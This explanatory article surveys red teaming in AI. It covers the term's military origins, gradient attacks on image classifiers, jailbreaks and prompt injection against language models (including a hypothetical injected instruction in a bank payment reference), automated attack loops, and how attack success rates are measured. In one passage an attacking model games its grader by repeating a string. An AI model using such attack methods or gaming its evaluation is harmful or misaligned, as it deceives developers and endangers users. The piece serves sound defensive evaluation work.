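# Red teaming in AI: technical attacks on models and team-based review compared

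## What does "red teaming" mean, and why does it name two different practices?

Red teaming means challenging a system, a plan or a belief at the request of the organisation that owns it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and computer-security teams used the term for decades before AI developers took it up in the early 2020s. These groups do not all use it for the same activity.

Suppose a bank is about to release a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and can move money between their accounts. The bank asks one group to make the assistant misbehave. Its members type requests, some of them devious, to see whether the assistant will disclose a stranger's balance or make an unauthorised payment, then hand over a list of the inputs that worked. A second group reads the release plan and questions the people who wrote it, without testing the assistant. Its members ask why the bank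 expects customers to check the assistant's answers, who takes over when it fails at midnight, and whether the savings forecast depends on call-centre staff leaving before anyone knows how well the assistant works. This group delivers an argument that may lead the bank to postpone the release or drop the product.

Attacking the assistant is technical adversarial testing, which means searching, by hand or with a program, for inputs that make a model or AI product fail. Questioning the plan is team-based red teaming, in which a group of people challenges an organisation's plans, assumptions or decisions by criticising them or playing an opponent. People ordinarily call both practices "red teaming", so a company that says it has red-teamed a product could have done either.

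### The AI terms

The bank's assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model writes its answers by making such predictions over and over. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. Besides the user's question, it usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has looked up, all joined into one stretch of text.

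After only this initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful output. It makes some answers much less likely but does not add a rule that the program looks up before it replies, so attackers can hope to find a wording that gets past it.

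An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then proposes the next action. The bank's assistant can move money, so it is an agent, though a modest one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that people can write jailbreaks in ordinary language without access to the model's inner workings, which helps explain why so many try. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides the ones the model should follow. The user may type it directly, or, in an indirect prompt injection, someone else may hide it in content the model reads, such as a web page or an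 email. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of an indirect injection. For example, if a fraudster hid an instruction in the reference line of a payment and an AI assistant obeyed it, the customer would lose the money without having typed anything unusual.

Test results mean little without a threat model, which in security work is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. An assistant may withstand a bored customer but not a criminal group with programmers and a budget. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), describe it as the risk or risks for which the testers are evaluating the model. "Disclosing account data" is a threat model in this looser sense, but in the stricter sense it is only the attacker's goal and leaves out how strong an attacker the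 testers had in mind.

### Where the word comes from

Armies had people play the enemy long before the term "red team" came into use. The Prussian army introduced its war game, the Kriegsspiel, in 1824. Officers commanded imaginary troops on a map while an umpire moved the pieces and decided what each side could see. Henning (2021) calls it the first professional war game in any military organisation in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*.

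A popular account also traces the colours to this game. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) repeats a version in which the army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy, and the idea of a red team has persisted ever since. The date is wrong, because 1812 is when the elder Reisswitz, the game's inventor, presented an early version to the king. The supposed meaning of the colours is also doubtful. The rules of 1862 do give one side red pieces and the other blue, but Richard Clarke, who edited the modern English edition, TooFatLardies' *Kriegsspiel 1862*, notes that both colours represented Prussian forces, because the game existed to train Prussian officers. That is one of at least 18 rulebooks that appeared between 1824 and 1903, and Henning found that historians had done little systematic work on them, so another may follow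 the convention in the story.

Even so, a continuous line from Prussia to the Pentagon looks unlikely, because American planners between the world wars used colours differently. Their "Red" was the British Empire, and the US Navy's opponent in games at its Naval War College was Japan, or "Orange". Students there played both sides. Rosenberg, in *Being "Red"*, explains that the college had no dedicated Orange team because officers assumed that the Japanese navy would use tactics much like their own. Japanese commanders then repeatedly surprised the US Navy with their tactics between Pearl Harbor and the Guadalcanal campaign, and Rosenberg counts the games' neglect of enemy tactics among the causes. The college did not get a permanent "Opposition Team" until April 1976, when a small detachment from naval intelligence was given the job of playing the Soviet side as Soviet commanders would. The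 team was also meant to keep games from turning into personal contests, as they often had, between American officers who cared more about beating each other than about playing either side realistically.

By that time "red team" was an established term elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues, relying on histories by Micah Zenko and Hussein Abbass, report that the US military formally applied it as early as the 1960s to groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, with a "blue team" for the United States. Majumdar and colleagues connect it with simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government. CSET also dates the term's popular use to Cold War simulations. This Cold War origin is the best supported of those proposed, and it shows that "red team" first meant someone standing in for an enemy.

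Two other stories concern criticism more than enemies. The Catholic Church did have a devil's advocate, an official who argued against proposed saints. *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023), a history published in the CIA's own journal, credits the office to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. The versions that circulate among writers on red teaming are less reliable. One review of Zenko's book on the subject, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire*, dates the office to the thirteenth century. Another, Small Wars Journal's *Red Team*, says Pope John Paul II eliminated it, but he only reduced its powers in 1983, and the Church still has a Promoter of the Faith, the official's formal title. The office is also not necessarily the source of later practices that resemble it. Marchio describes American intelligence officials who tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme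 after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and notes that its intended function was not exactly the Vatican's. They borrowed the name and the general idea of a formal challenge.

Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the attack in the same war. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it established a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite is more likely", to challenge prevailing assessments. This unit is well documented. There is less support for the popular story that Israel also adopted a "tenth man" rule, which requires the tenth person to disagree when nine agree. A newspaper article by Kaplan (2017), *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, presents the Tenth Man as a key idea to come out of the post-war inquiry, but Majumdar and colleagues judge the rule "somewhat fictionalized" and attribute its fame to the film *World War Z*.

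### Three jobs under one name

By the early 2000s, American officials were using "red team" both for a group that plays the enemy and for an in-house critic. The fullest attempt to clarify the term is *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board defined a red team as one that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. It admitted that the boundary between red teams and other management tools was not sharp, and it distinguished three types of red team.

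Surrogate adversaries play an opponent or competitor. The board's examples included the "opposing forces" that American units fight in training, teams that invent counters to future American weapons, and teams that attack an information or computer system. Some of these teams imitate a particular enemy, while others look for any technical means of defeating the system, whether or not a known enemy would think of it. The Navy's long-running programme to find weaknesses in its own missile submarines took the second approach.

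Devil's advocates criticise the enterprise's assumptions, strategies and plans, and sometimes offer alternatives. The board cited Donald Rumsfeld's 1998 commission on ballistic missile threats. The commission examined the intelligence agencies' existing data, set out other paths that adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat without attacking any system.

Sources of independent judgment are typically advisory boards, often made up of people who have held senior posts in industry or government. They give feedback on the ideas of whoever appointed them. They don't have to imitate an enemy or argue a contrary case, and of the three types they are the furthest from the usual meaning of "red team".

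The board called its own view of red teaming "expanded", and its historical appendix described the current use of the term as relatively new. Not everyone adopted the expanded meaning. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, still warned readers that Zenko's book used "red-teaming" more broadly than normal. To this reviewer, the term normally meant thinking like the enemy.

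Technical testing of AI comes mainly from the practice of using a surrogate adversary, which reached AI through computer security. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with pioneering red teams in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified computer systems. They say that groups of hired experts did much the same work in the following decade under the name "tiger teams". The security profession came to distinguish red teams from penetration testers, who try to break into a system whose defenders usually know about the test. A red team imitates a real intruder more fully. It may trick employees or walk into the building, and it gives the defenders no warning. According to CSET, the AI community adopted "red-teaming" from cybersecurity.

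The methods are similar. Someone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot stands in for a hostile user, much as the NSA's evaluators stood in for a foreign intruder. The older teams also limited what the mock attacker could know, as a threat model does. The board described one missile-defence team made up entirely of British citizens, who could learn about the American system only from foreign and unclassified American sources and had no contact with the people building it. But some AI testing involves no adversary. A tester who checks whether a model gives biased answers to innocent questions is imitating an ordinary customer, which is closer to the Navy's open-ended search for weaknesses than to playing the Soviet fleet.

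The practice of criticizing plans developed separately. Majumdar and colleagues describe how, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, the US Army built a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers and officials to challenge assumptions and consider other perspectives. The CIA created a unit called Red Cell in the same period. When AI companies looked for people to red-team chatbots, they borrowed from the hackers and took little from the Leavenworth tradition.

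### How the word narrowed after 2023

In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public red-teaming competition for generative AI, co-hosted by the White House. CSET reports that thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from various companies. Participants attacked the models by typing prompts, with tasks such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a credit card number that the organisers had made up. Meanwhile, companies were publicising the expert "red teams" that had tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. CSET argues that the competition and these announcements together spread the impression that red-teaming an AI mostly means prompting it.

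In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI gave the term an official definition in the United States. The order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times by Feffer and colleagues' count. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition covered a broad range of flaws, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse, and did not mention prompts. But it narrowed the target to AI systems, so it would have excluded the bank's second group, which examined a release plan. Majumdar and colleagues quote a later, even narrower definition for language models, in which participants interact with the model to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour.

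Companies' red teaming was at times broader than what the public saw. CSET notes that Google's account of its red teaming covered attempts to steal a model and to plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and that NVIDIA's included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure.

Critics agree that the current usage is unsatisfactory but disagree about how to fix it. CSET wants "red teaming" to return to its cybersecurity meaning. It argues that prompting a chatbot is closer to stress-testing software than to imitating an intruder, and that a definition built around prompts leaves out the many AI systems that take no written instructions. Such a definition also shifts the work towards safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) and away from security (defending against people who would steal the model, corrupt its training data or extract private information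 through it).

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, which cybersecurity and then AI reduced to a hunt for flaws in something already built. They think a red team should be able to ask, before any code exists, whether a problem needs AI at all, and they propose red teaming the whole system as well as the model. Their history is weaker than their proposal, because the Cold War red team stood in for the enemy and the Defense Science Board regarded the inclusion of critics as an expansion of the term. But whatever the term meant in 1965, an organisation can have good reason to challenge its plans, and it cannot do that by testing a finished model.

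Feffer and colleagues are more interested in the consequences of "red teaming" having no single meaning than in finding a true one. They examined the research literature and six publicly reported exercises, conducted at DEF CON and on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others used early rounds to decide where to look next. Some had a specific worry, such as national security, while others asked testers to find anything "harmful". The testers were variously hand-picked experts, paid crowds, conference visitors or language models. Organisers of only three exercises published specific examples of the bad behaviour they had found. Six cases are few, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more privately than they disclose, but the exercises still varied widely. Yet in a survey they cite, 98% of respondents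 agreed at least somewhat that laboratories working towards human-level AI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is useful as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. They are criticising the claims people make for red teaming, which doesn't settle whether a given test was any good. To settle that, they propose that organisers record which version of the model the team tested, which safeguards were on, what the threat model was, who was on the team, how much time and computing power they had, and what would have counted as success.

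## How are attacks used to test a machine-learning model?

The record that Feffer and colleagues want from every red-teaming exercise takes a compact form when the system under test is an image classifier, a program that puts each picture into one of a fixed list of categories. The tester starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and looks for a small change that makes it go wrong. Call the picture x, its correct category y, the change d and the budget e. To a computer x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Developers already have a number for how wrong the model is, the loss, which they use in training. It is low when the model gives the correct category a high probability and high when it doesn't. The test is then a problem in optimisation:

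maximise L(x + d, y), where every element of d lies between −e and +e

L is the loss, and x + d is an adversarial example if it fools the model. This formula specifies much of a threat model, since it assumes that the attacker wants to cause an error and can change every pixel, but each by at most e.

The budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, the tester could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone allowed to shift each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same grey square. A common budget for small photographs is 8/255, which lets each pixel shift by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. A person will barely notice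 such a change. Resisting changes of this size is a minimum requirement, because a model that does so may still fail on a rotated picture or a road sign with a sticker on it.

The idea of attacking machine-learning models is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently using optimisation to fool neural networks in 2013.

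### Why small changes add up

Suppose a toy classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds the results, and approves a case when the sum is above zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it approves. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the score falls to 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, so the classifier no longer approves the case. The drop of 0.5 equals the maximum change per input multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.5 × 1.0).

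Halving an input is an obvious change. But if the classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, the weights' total size is 10, and changing each input by only 0.05 can lower the score by the same 0.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score can change by the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A photograph can easily have 100,000 inputs, so very small changes to each one can add up to a large change in the score.

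Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its upward and downward pushes on the score mostly cancel. In the example with 1,000 inputs, changing each input by 0.05 in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.016, about a thirtieth as much as the attack. A model can therefore give stable results on randomly noisy data and still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the noise.

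### From one step to many

A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the worst change. Its gradient does a similar job. For each number in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Developers compute gradients all the time to adjust a network's weights during training, and the same procedure works for the pixels. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

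d = e × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read the altered digits easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the toy classifier. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how the output bends as the input moves, and found more bends along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. Testers can still use the attack without knowing why it works.

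A single large step can overshoot if the loss curves, so projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many small ones. At each step, it recomputes the gradient, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the tester can restart it from other points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

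A search using projected gradient descent (PGD) could get stuck at one input and miss a much worse one nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different inputs, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence is limited to the networks they tried and does not prove that no worse input exists.

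How hard the tester searches changes the result. One network, trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. With the same limit on how much each picture could be altered, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under projected gradient descent (PGD) with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. AutoAttack, now the usual test, combines four attacks and can find weaknesses that PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of the same classifiers under both. One fell from 48.4% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack, and another from 51.8% to 49.5%. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a stronger search may succeed where an earlier one failed, so measured accuracy under attack is always an upper limit on the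 true figure.

### What the tester can see

To run a gradient attack, the tester needs the model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access.

With white-box access, the tester knows the model's design and all its weights, and can observe its internal states and compute any gradient. This is the setting for everything described so far.

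With black-box access and scores, the tester can submit any input and see the model's probabilities, but not its internals. That is often enough to work out the gradient by trial. In the toy classifier, if raising the first input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, that input's weight is 0.5, and the tester can find the other weights with two more queries. Changing 100,000 pixels one at a time would be slow, so practical methods estimate the gradient from fewer, carefully chosen queries.

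With black-box access, the tester may see only the model's final answer, with no measure of confidence. The toy classifier would return "approve" or "refuse", and most small changes to the input would not affect that answer. One solution is to start with an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original picture, and move it step by step towards the original, discarding any step that makes the model right again. The search ends with an input that is close to the original but that the model still gets wrong. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

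An attacker without the weights can instead train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. Many of the resulting adversarial examples also work on the target. Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network. The resulting pictures reduced the original's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the direct attack, so keeping the weights secret helped, but not a great deal.

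An organisation that built its own model can give its testers full access to it, while a bank that rents one through an online service may see only the model's text output. There is a good case for giving testers as much access as possible, even when real attackers will have less, because secrets leak, attacks developed on a substitute model can work on the real one, and attackers have years to find what a tester must find in a few weeks. Nasr and colleagues follow the convention in security research of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

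However, white-box tests are a poor guide to what real attackers do. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had been uncertain about and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing gradients.

### Defences that hid the gradient

An obvious defence against attacks guided by gradients is to make the gradients useless. Several research groups did so in the late 2010s, some without realising it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, all meant to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or too unstable to follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and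 one partly, within the attack limits that the defences' designers had set.

One defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off switches, like the marks on a thermometer. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't flip a switch, so attackers had no gradient to follow. On its own, this defence seemed to preserve 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended model normally to get its answer, but replaced each switch with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was accurate enough to guide an attack that reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

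Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over the random choices. A third defence first cleaned up each picture with a generative model, a process so long that the gradient vanished before reaching the pixels. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy, but an attack that again used an approximate gradient reduced this to 9%.

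In all these cases the weakness remained, and the defence had only disabled the method testers used to find it. Such a defence could even make a model easier to attack. Combined with training on attacks, the thermometer defence had seemed to achieve 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% achieved by such training alone. The defence had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model had learned to resist only weak ones.

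Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- one-step attacks do better than repeated ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of the five signs of hidden gradients should appear if the attacker's search is working properly, since more steps, more information or more freedom should never hurt the attacker. The thermometer defence showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples borrowed from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Researchers then began to treat any defence with none of the five signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in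 *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients and cannot settle whether a defence is sound.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a serious test of a defence requires an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, uses everything known about that defence, and accepts no limits except those in the threat model. This makes testing harder to standardise, because each new defence may need a new attack. It also makes the two sides' tasks unequal, because no number of failed attacks can confirm a defence that one successful attack would refute.

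### Why text is harder to search

Language models also have gradients, so researchers first tried to attack them in the same way as image classifiers, but with less success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nearly everything that made the image problem tractable is missing for language models.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can only swap one token for another. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so the effect of a swap may be quite different from what the gradient suggests. This makes it harder to search for an attack on text than on images. There are astronomically many possible images too, but the gradient can guide the search through them.

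The best-known gradient method for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, gets round this by using the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens. It then tries them on the model, keeps the best and repeats the process. Nasr and colleagues note that the original version took 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues thought such searches were little better than random. That judgement is already becoming outdated, as *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, starting from more than 30 published methods of this kind, designed new ones that outperformed them all.

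An attacker who alters a picture of a cat must keep it looking like a cat, because the right answer depends on what the picture shows. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, so nothing naturally limits what the attacker can write. The developer wants the model never to explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user types, so any text of any length is a legitimate attack. A tester can still set limits, such as letting the attacker control only one email in an assistant's inbox, but these come from the product rather than the mathematics.

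The loss is also hard to define. For a picture, it measures the distance from the correct category, but there is no formula for how harmful an answer is. Researchers often substitute something they can compute, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. But a model can agree and then write something useless, or give dangerous advice without first agreeing, so a person or another model has to read the answer and decide whether the attack worked.

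### The loop behind most attacks

Despite these differences, Nasr and colleagues find that most attacks on language models repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates the method for proposing new ones. PGD also fits this pattern, relying mostly on the gradient to find better inputs.

Testers might want to know whether a hidden instruction in a payment reference could make the bank's chat assistant disclose an account balance. To use a gradient-based attack, they would need the model's weights. A program would use the gradient to propose token swaps in the instruction, score each swap by how probable it made the disclosure, keep the best one and repeat.

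A search-based testing program can work from the assistant's replies alone. In the version Nasr and colleagues built, a language model receives a sample of earlier attempts, with their scores and the assistant's replies, and writes new variants. The program runs these against the assistant and stores the results. It groups attempts by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps the best in each group so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

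Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's own weights. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, showed it the target's response and a score after each try, and counted only the best one. After running 32 sessions on each test case, they trained the attacker to make the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Against one defence, the attacker made almost no progress at first, then had a few partial successes and improved quickly, so a tester who had stopped early would have reported that the defence worked.

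People run the same loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed an attack into a web page, watched the AI agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. An automatic check tested whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. Shorter attacks earned more points, so competitors had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

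All four versions depend heavily on how attempts are scored. A pass-or-fail score doesn't guide the search, because a near miss gets the same score as a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model comment on each attempt and grade it. But an attacker that learns from a grade will also learn to exploit the grader. In one test, the goal was to make the model print a particular phrase, and the score measured how probable the phrase was. The attacker discovered that repeating a string many times makes a language model likely to echo it. This raised its score without showing whether the defence worked, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

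A search that finds one successful trick can reach a high count most quickly by producing variants of it, but a more varied list of failures is more useful to a developer who wants to know where a model is weak. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, address this by constraining the search. Their program looks for a set of prompts with the greatest total severity across six categories of failure, such as leaking data and misusing tools. The set may not exceed a fixed size, its prompts must differ by a minimum amount, and a minimum share of the categories must contain at least one prompt that scores above a threshold. In their experiments, removing the diversity requirement made the search produce repeated templates, and removing the coverage requirement left whole categories unexplored.

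### From found attacks to training data

The simplest way to fix the weaknesses that testers find is adversarial training, which means training the model on the attacks that exposed them. For an image classifier, developers add the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels. For a language model, they pair each attack with the response the model should have given, such as a refusal or an answer that ignores the injected instruction.

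Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training examples, of the maximum of L(x + d, y) over all permitted d

The inner maximum is the attack from the start of this section. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the worst version of each picture that the attack can find. For each batch of pictures, the developer runs PGD against the model's current weights, then updates the weights using the altered pictures. Rerunning PGD for every batch adapts the attacks to each change in the model.

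Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it. They could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below 47%, close to its designers' own figure, and they found no sign of a hidden gradient. The defence has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the main public catalogue, and the most robust one for CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget. It still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong, on a problem that researchers chose for its simplicity.

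Adversarial training also requires much more computation, since seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to every update of the weights. It also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared each model with a conventionally trained one of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation budget. A bank might accept such a loss in a fraud filter under constant attack, but not in a program that sorts the post.

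Many developers save effort by collecting attacks once, from red teamers or published lists, and training on the collection. Early image experiments show the weakness of training on a narrow set of attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step attacks with large budgets had no resistance to PGD. The networks had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that the one-step method produces, even though those attacks were computed afresh during training. A fixed list covers an even narrower set. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models, including three that relied on training against known attacks, and concluded that such training does not generalise to an attacker who adapts.

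Training a model on a few kinds of attack can also protect it against some others, at least when the attacks stay the same. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter retrained on only two kinds of disguised message, those with extra characters inserted and those with invisible ones. On other visible disguises, such as deleted or swapped characters, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on all of them. It remained too weak against encoding tricks, in which a message looks normal on screen but is made up of different characters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports similar results for a model that picks one option from a list. Training on one kind of inserted sentence protected it almost as well against other kinds. But training on scrambled characters cut the success of that same attack by only 5.8 points, and the success of attacks using unusual Unicode characters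 by 3.7.

Training a model on known attacks can protect it against similar ones, which is worth doing because many real attackers copy what they find online. But it is hard to predict which attacks will be similar enough for the training to help, and an attacker who is free to choose will look for a different kind.

Once a developer has trained a model on a list of attacks, the list is of little use as a test, because the model may refuse every item on it and still fail against a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack on a defence to the test data that researchers hold back when they train a model. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the testers have to attack it again, adapting their attack to the new version.

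## What does an attack success rate show?

Testers usually summarize a round of attacks with the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal. Suppose the bank's testers list 50 things that its chat assistant must never do, such as disclosing a stranger's balance, and make 20 attempts at each. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, with at least one success on 15 of the 50 items, the success rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per test case. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the assistant look safer, so a manager who wants to release it will probably quote that one.

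### Small chances and many attempts

If every attempt at a test case has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100, so a success rate per test case means little unless the tester also gives K, the number of attempts allowed per case. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A hundred rewordings of one trick may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the figures suggest.

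A rate per attempt can mislead too, because it averages over requests. For example, one model might always answer two of ten forbidden requests and never answer the other eight, while another answers each of the ten one time in five. Both have a success rate of 20% per attempt. But after 50 attempts at each request, an attacker would have answers to two of the requests from the first model and almost certainly to all ten from the second.

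Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect. They put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, repeating each request 49 times at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. At all but the most random settings, about 20% of individual answers complied. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because the model occasionally answered requests that it had always refused at less random settings.

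Public contests show how far apart the two rates can be. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to misdirect AI agents built on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both one violation in every 25 chats and a 100% attack success rate on the company's contest platform. Both figures can be correct if the 100% is the share of targets that someone broke at least once.

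In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people defeated every challenge, yet in one of them the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%. In another, 28.8% of submissions worked against the undefended model and 43.7% against the defended one. The defence may not have helped the attackers. Shorter attacks earned a bonus, so many competitors probably resubmitted trimmed versions of successful attacks, and a rate per attempt counts every version.

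When no attempt succeeds, the same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Zero successes in 300 independent trials therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same result. The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If the bank's testers took theirs at random from a public list of jailbreaks, the bound covers the rest of that list, but not a new attack written by a fraudster who has read the assistant's refusals.

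### Comparisons that mix the two rates

Researchers often use success rates to argue that one attack is better than another, but Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily such comparisons can mislead. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies a model's settings, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-swapping search. They drew 392 answers to each request for their own method and kept the most promising one, but drew only one answer per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot establish which method is better.

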